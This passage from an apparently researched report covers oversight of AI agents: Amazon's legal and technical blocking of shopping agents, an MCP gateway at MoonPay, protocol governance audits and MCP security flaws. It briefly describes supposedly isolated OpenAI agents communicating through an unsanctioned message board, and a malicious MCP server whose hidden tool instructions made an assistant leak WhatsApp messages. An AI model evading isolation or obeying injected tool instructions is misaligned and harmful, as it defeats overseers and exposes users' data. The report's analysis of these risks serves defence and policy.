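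The case then returned to the lower court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The contract claim raises the different question of whether a company can forbid agents in the terms its customers accept and enforce that ban against the agent's maker.

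### Amazon blocks Meta's Muse

A website can refuse an agent it can recognise without going to court. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent Meta had launched that month. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" had violated Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that users' details go into secure storage and that the agent cannot see their passwords.

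The August ruling may protect Meta less than Perplexity. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If Muse's requests go straight from that machine to Amazon, the judges' main reason for treating the user as the one accessing the site is weaker. Meta would then have a legal reason to move the agent onto users' own devices, where it would be harder to distinguish from a person.

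### What MoonPay's gateway logs and blocks

An employer can control agents more easily than a shop can, because it can decide which software its staff use and where their traffic goes. MoonPay, a payments company that exchanges ordinary money for digital assets, began by controlling AI tools through employees' browsers. Staff then connected assistants to email, calendars and internal messaging through MCP, which the browser controls did not cover. The security team had no reliable list of the MCP servers in use and no record of what agents did through them.

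The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry* describes the gateway that MoonPay installed after a 30-day trial. The gateway records the user, prompt, tool call and result for the traffic it handles. It blocks MCP servers that the company has not approved and checks the agent application against an approved list. Administrators can set permissions for each server, tool and team.

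Other rules check the content of a request for personal data, card numbers, passwords, commands that would destroy data, and hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A company can first run these rules in a mode that only logs what they would have stopped, so that it can find false alarms before they interrupt anyone's work. Banks face the same problem of false alarms in sanctions screening.

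By September 2026 the gateway covered more than 200 MCP servers and 60,000 agent sessions. These figures come from an account that MoonPay wrote with Speakeasy, which sells the gateway and belongs to the foundation that published the account. They measure the gateway's coverage, not how many harmful actions it stopped or how often it blocked legitimate work. They still show that a company can make one gateway the standard route for assistants from several AI developers.

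Many companies do not yet control their agents through a gateway. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations have agents in use without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge. A gateway also collects a lot of information about employees, since a log of prompts can reveal what they are worried about or do not know.

### Which lawful agents are shut out

Most documented refusals concern agents from Amazon's competitors. By November 2025 Amazon had set rules against several crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Modern Retail (2025) reported that the rules covered crawlers tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity, and then "ChatGPT-User", which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

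Amazon says it refuses agents for security and privacy reasons, and agents that store passwords do create a risk. But Amazon also earned $68 billion from advertising last year, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the advertisements. Both motives lead to the same refusals, so the refusals alone can't show which matters more to Amazon.

Amazon's conduct makes its position harder to defend. A spokesperson said that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Yet Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes a stationery seller who did not sell on Amazon and found that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders on her site for its customers. She did not mind at first, but people began to complain because the automatically generated listings were sometimes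 wrong.

Other shops have made the opposite choice. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, admitted Muse. People whose agents cannot enter Amazon can also still shop there themselves, so they lose much less than someone whose bank account is closed, except perhaps if they rely on an agent because of a disability.

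The exclusion of small developers is still mostly a prediction. Visa requires vetting, but whether this keeps hobbyists out will depend on its cost and on whether shops refuse agents that lack Visa's approval. People who run an openly published agent at home can sign its requests under Web Bot Auth, but a shop that has never heard of them has little reason to trust their key. Customers without a bank card could not use the card networks' schemes at all. People who lost their accounts through de-risking would then lack access to agents too.

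Some proposals would make such refusals routine. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only agents that a legal registry ties to a responsible person or company. This would help victims find someone to sue, but would also exclude harmless agents whose owners had not registered them.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, fears a different result of the Amazon case. If websites turn to contract terms to keep agents out, people could break a contract without knowing it unless they check the terms of every site they visit. Goldman accepts that websites need some legal power to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need.

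## 2026: what audits and measurements of agent protocols show

Agent protocols alone give an outside overseer few ways to monitor or control agents. A 2026 comparison of five protocols found none with a complete system for admitting agents, involving a person or keeping an audit trail. A count of public MCP tools shows that a few servers receive most of the downloads. It also shows that agents increasingly work through browsers and other general tools, and it is hard to tell from protocol messages what an agent is using these tools for.

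### Five protocols and six functions

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked each specification for six functions that they think a group of agents needs in order to make decisions together:

- Membership: rules for admitting and removing agents and giving them roles.
- Deliberation: a structured way to make, challenge and defend claims.
- Voting: a way to turn the agents' preferences into a decision.
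- Dissent: a record of minority views in the final decision.
- Human escalation: conditions under which a decision goes to a person with authority.
- Audit: a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct the decision.

In one example, a company asks five agents whether a planned computer system meets its compliance rules. One agent objects that nobody has shown that stored data will be encrypted. The agents vote without seeing each other's votes, and the question goes to a human executive if their average confidence is below 0.6.

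A protocol earned two points for each function its specification fully defined and one for each it partly covered, for a maximum of 12. The table includes ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Protocol | What it partly covers | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit, through sessions and structured replies | 1 |
| A2A | Membership, through agent cards that a directory can list | 1 |
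| ACP | Membership, through roles in a conversation, and deliberation, through offers and counter-offers | 2 |
| ANP | Nothing | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Membership, through a public register, and audit, through the blockchain's history | 2 |

No protocol fully covered any function, and none even partly covered voting, dissent or human escalation. ACP's score matters little in practice because IBM had merged the protocol into A2A the year before.

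Only three of these six functions matter for outside oversight. Membership determines whether someone can exclude an agent, human escalation determines whether a person reviews a risky action, and audit determines whether investigators can later find out what happened. A regulator does not need agents to debate, vote or record dissent to stop a fraudulent one. On the three relevant functions, ERC-8004 scores 2 out of 6, ANP scores 0 and the other protocols each score 1.

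Kang and Diponegoro based these scores on what a specification defines, not on what people can build with it. SWIFT's MT103 format would also score close to zero by that standard, even though SWIFT decides who may join its network and bank employees review the payments that a filter flags.

Operators can likewise supply what the agent protocols lack. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes a register of agents, access rules and activity logs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68 per cent of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Agents can therefore have oversight despite the protocols' low scores, but it depends on their operators' choices.

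Developers could also add the missing functions to A2A as extensions. Nobody had proposed such an extension by June 2026, but Kang and Diponegoro thought the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months.

### MCP after the July 2026 revision

Kang and Diponegoro assessed the November 2025 version of MCP and gave it only one point, for audit. That point was based partly on sessions, which the maintainers removed in July 2026.

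The maintainers also deprecated MCP's logging feature, which means it will work for at least another year but new software should not use it. This is a small loss for oversight because the feature only lets a server send log messages to the client, and under the July rules only if the client requests them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends alternatives such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

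In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe asks whether a company could find out what an agent did wrong and who authorised it. Duraphe criticises MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is slightly too strong on tracing, since the July version standardised the field names for trace identifiers. But these identifiers remain optional and do not show who approved a request.

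Duraphe gives MCP more credit for enterprise-managed authorisation, an extension that lets a company use its existing login provider, such as Okta, to decide which agents may reach which systems and to withdraw that access later. This amounts to a form of membership, but only inside companies that adopt it. If Mara's employer finds that an assistant is leaking data and bars it, other companies do not learn of the decision and will keep admitting the assistant.

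Human review has also become slightly more orderly. Since July, a server may ask the user to confirm a step only while it is handling a request from that user's client, so every question can be traced to something the user or the agent started. Kang and Diponegoro do not count these questions as escalation, because no rule about risk or confidence triggers them. A question before an irreversible step may still be more useful to an overseer than a rule about agents' confidence. The weakness is that the server decides whether to ask and must trust the client to pass the question to a person.

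The specification is also weak evidence of what developers do in practice. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May, describes many implementations that keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, and many that have no login checks. The agency gives no counts, so the extent of the problem is unclear. The July version of the specification still leaves both logging and authorisation optional.

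### What 177,000 tools do

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied the tools themselves and collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Removing duplicates, unrelated code, unpopular entries and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, reason about it or change something. Human experts independently classified a sample and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. Stein also had monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers, taken from NPM and PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages.

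| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Downloads for tools that change something | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Downloads for general-purpose tools, such as browsers | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers that show signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

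Software development accounts for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. This partly reflects where the data comes from, since developers are most likely to install packages from NPM and PyPI. On Smithery, which also records uses of remote servers, software development's share of use was about 80 per cent.

Most tools that change something support work of moderate consequence, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the general pattern. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools for processing images but not for authorising prescriptions.

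A regulator could use such a count to track the growth in payment tools. The UK AI Security Institute developed the method partly with the Bank of England, and it requires no access to private data. It can also give early warning of new tools. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chat application and eight months before OpenAI did. But a server that can make payments may never have made one, so the rise from 47 to 1,578 does not show how much money agents spend.

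Counting public tools may also become less useful as AI writes more of the tools. Stein warns that the method would no longer work if agents could write reliable tools whenever they needed them, since they would have no reason to publish them.

### Downloads are concentrated, but traffic may not be

Thirteen servers received 79.3 per cent of the NPM downloads in Stein's data, and 13 received 42.9 per cent of the PyPI downloads. Registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub published servers that account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads on the two sites. About half of the PyPI downloads for which the country is known came from the United States. This looks like the pattern that Farrell and Newman describe, in which a few hubs are within reach of one government.

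A popular package is not necessarily a hub, however, because people run these packages on their own computers. Whether the publisher sees any traffic depends on what the package does. If an agent uses PayPal's server to send an invoice, the request goes to PayPal, which can read and refuse it. Microsoft publishes a popular server called Playwright that lets an agent control a web browser. If an agent uses it to visit an online shop, the shop receives the visit, but Microsoft doesn't necessarily find out. A chokepoint must be able to see and refuse requests, and Playwright could have millions of users without giving Microsoft either ability.

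NPM and PyPI can stop distributing a harmful server but, like MCP's official registry, they cannot switch it off for people who already use it.

Download counts also do not show how often agents call a tool, since one installation may lead to no calls or to thousands. They leave out remote servers, companies' internal tools and the ready-made connectors in chat applications. Traffic could therefore be more or less concentrated than downloads. It would be more concentrated if, for example, most people use a few built-in connectors. Only the operators have the data to determine which is true.

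### How much agents do outside the protocols

No published study seems to give the share of agents' activity that passes through MCP, A2A or a similar protocol. Stein calls the tool count a lower bound on what agents can do, because developers also connect agents directly to other companies' programming interfaces or build private tools.

The nearest available figures do not measure how many agent actions bypass the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, requests involving tool calls made up about 15 per cent of the text processed by late 2025, according to a study that Stein cites. That share includes calls to tools that do not use MCP. In MCP's announcement of its July version, a manager at the software company Honeycomb says that agents make nearly 20 per cent of the company's interactive queries. This shows heavy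 use by agents, but only of one service for developers.

Even traffic that uses MCP can reveal little. If Mara's assistant calls a reservation firm's booking tool, the request that passes through her employer's gateway contains `book_flight`, a name and a date. If the assistant books the same flight through a browser tool, the gateway may carry only instructions to open a page, type some text and click a button. Someone reviewing that traffic would need to know what was on the page to tell that the last click bought a ticket. To the airline, the assistant looks like an ordinary visitor.

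General-purpose tools weaken the condition of visibility, and they already account for half of the downloads. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear use and a clear risk, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. An employer can block the cryptocurrency tool by name. Blocking the browser would stop much of the agent's legitimate work, so the employer has to judge each action or ask the user to approve it. Users who get many approval requests may stop reading them.

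An employer can learn more by looking at the computer itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents in companies, describes a working agent as a chain of programs: the host, the MCP servers it has started, and the browsers and command-line programs those servers control. Detection software can look for that chain, and it can find the files where applications list their MCP servers even when no agent is running. The detector tested in the paper read only the files in a user's profile, so it missed servers that a developer had listed in a single project's folder. A government could not use this method widely without access to people's computers.

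Agents may also create their own channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Security flaws and slow repairs

Oversight through a protocol also requires that attackers cannot easily impersonate its users. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues tested remote MCP servers that had authorisation. Of these servers, 96.6 per cent had a flaw connected with Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a new application register itself automatically before asking for access.

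Some of these flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes, which an application exchanges for an access token. An attacker with a stolen code might be able to act in the user's name, and the server would then record those actions as the user's. The figure does not mean that attackers had broken into 96.6 per cent of the servers. It also excludes servers with no authorisation, which admit everyone and so issue no codes to intercept.

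The method placed a heavy burden on server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. In November 2025 MCP's maintainers began to prefer the method that identifies an application by a web address, but they kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. They deprecated the old method in July 2026. Their rules require at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature, so the fallback will stay in the specification until at least July 2027, and individual servers may support it for longer.

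Anthropic declined the fix proposed for local servers and left protection to the developers of host applications. The fix would also have broken existing software. Each new server adds to the work of adopting the fix, because the server's developer would have to adapt that server too.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a lasting security deficit in MCP are present, though they do not claim to have shown that one already exists. The history of the internet supports their argument. IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of users. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that a website's address is genuine, dates from 2005 and has single-digit adoption. Both technologies worked, but early adopters had to do the work of deploying them for a benefit that depended largely on others adopting them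 too.

HTTPS spread slowly for similar reasons, except for payments. Websites used it for those long before browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, because the card industry required it and shops that ignored the rule risked losing the ability to take cards. SWIFT's security programme works in a similar way, since a bank that neglects it may lose the trust of its correspondents. MCP's maintainers have no service to withhold from a careless server operator, but card networks, large model providers and employers do.

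Some weaknesses have no reliable fix that anyone could require. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected an assistant to two servers, one for WhatsApp and one malicious. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then replaced the description with hidden instructions that led the assistant to hand over WhatsApp messages. Better models may resist such tricks, but a model update can also introduce new weaknesses, so test results for the assistant soon go out of date.

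Outside the laboratory, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved properly for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Safer registration would not have prevented either attack, because in both cases the user had chosen to install the server.
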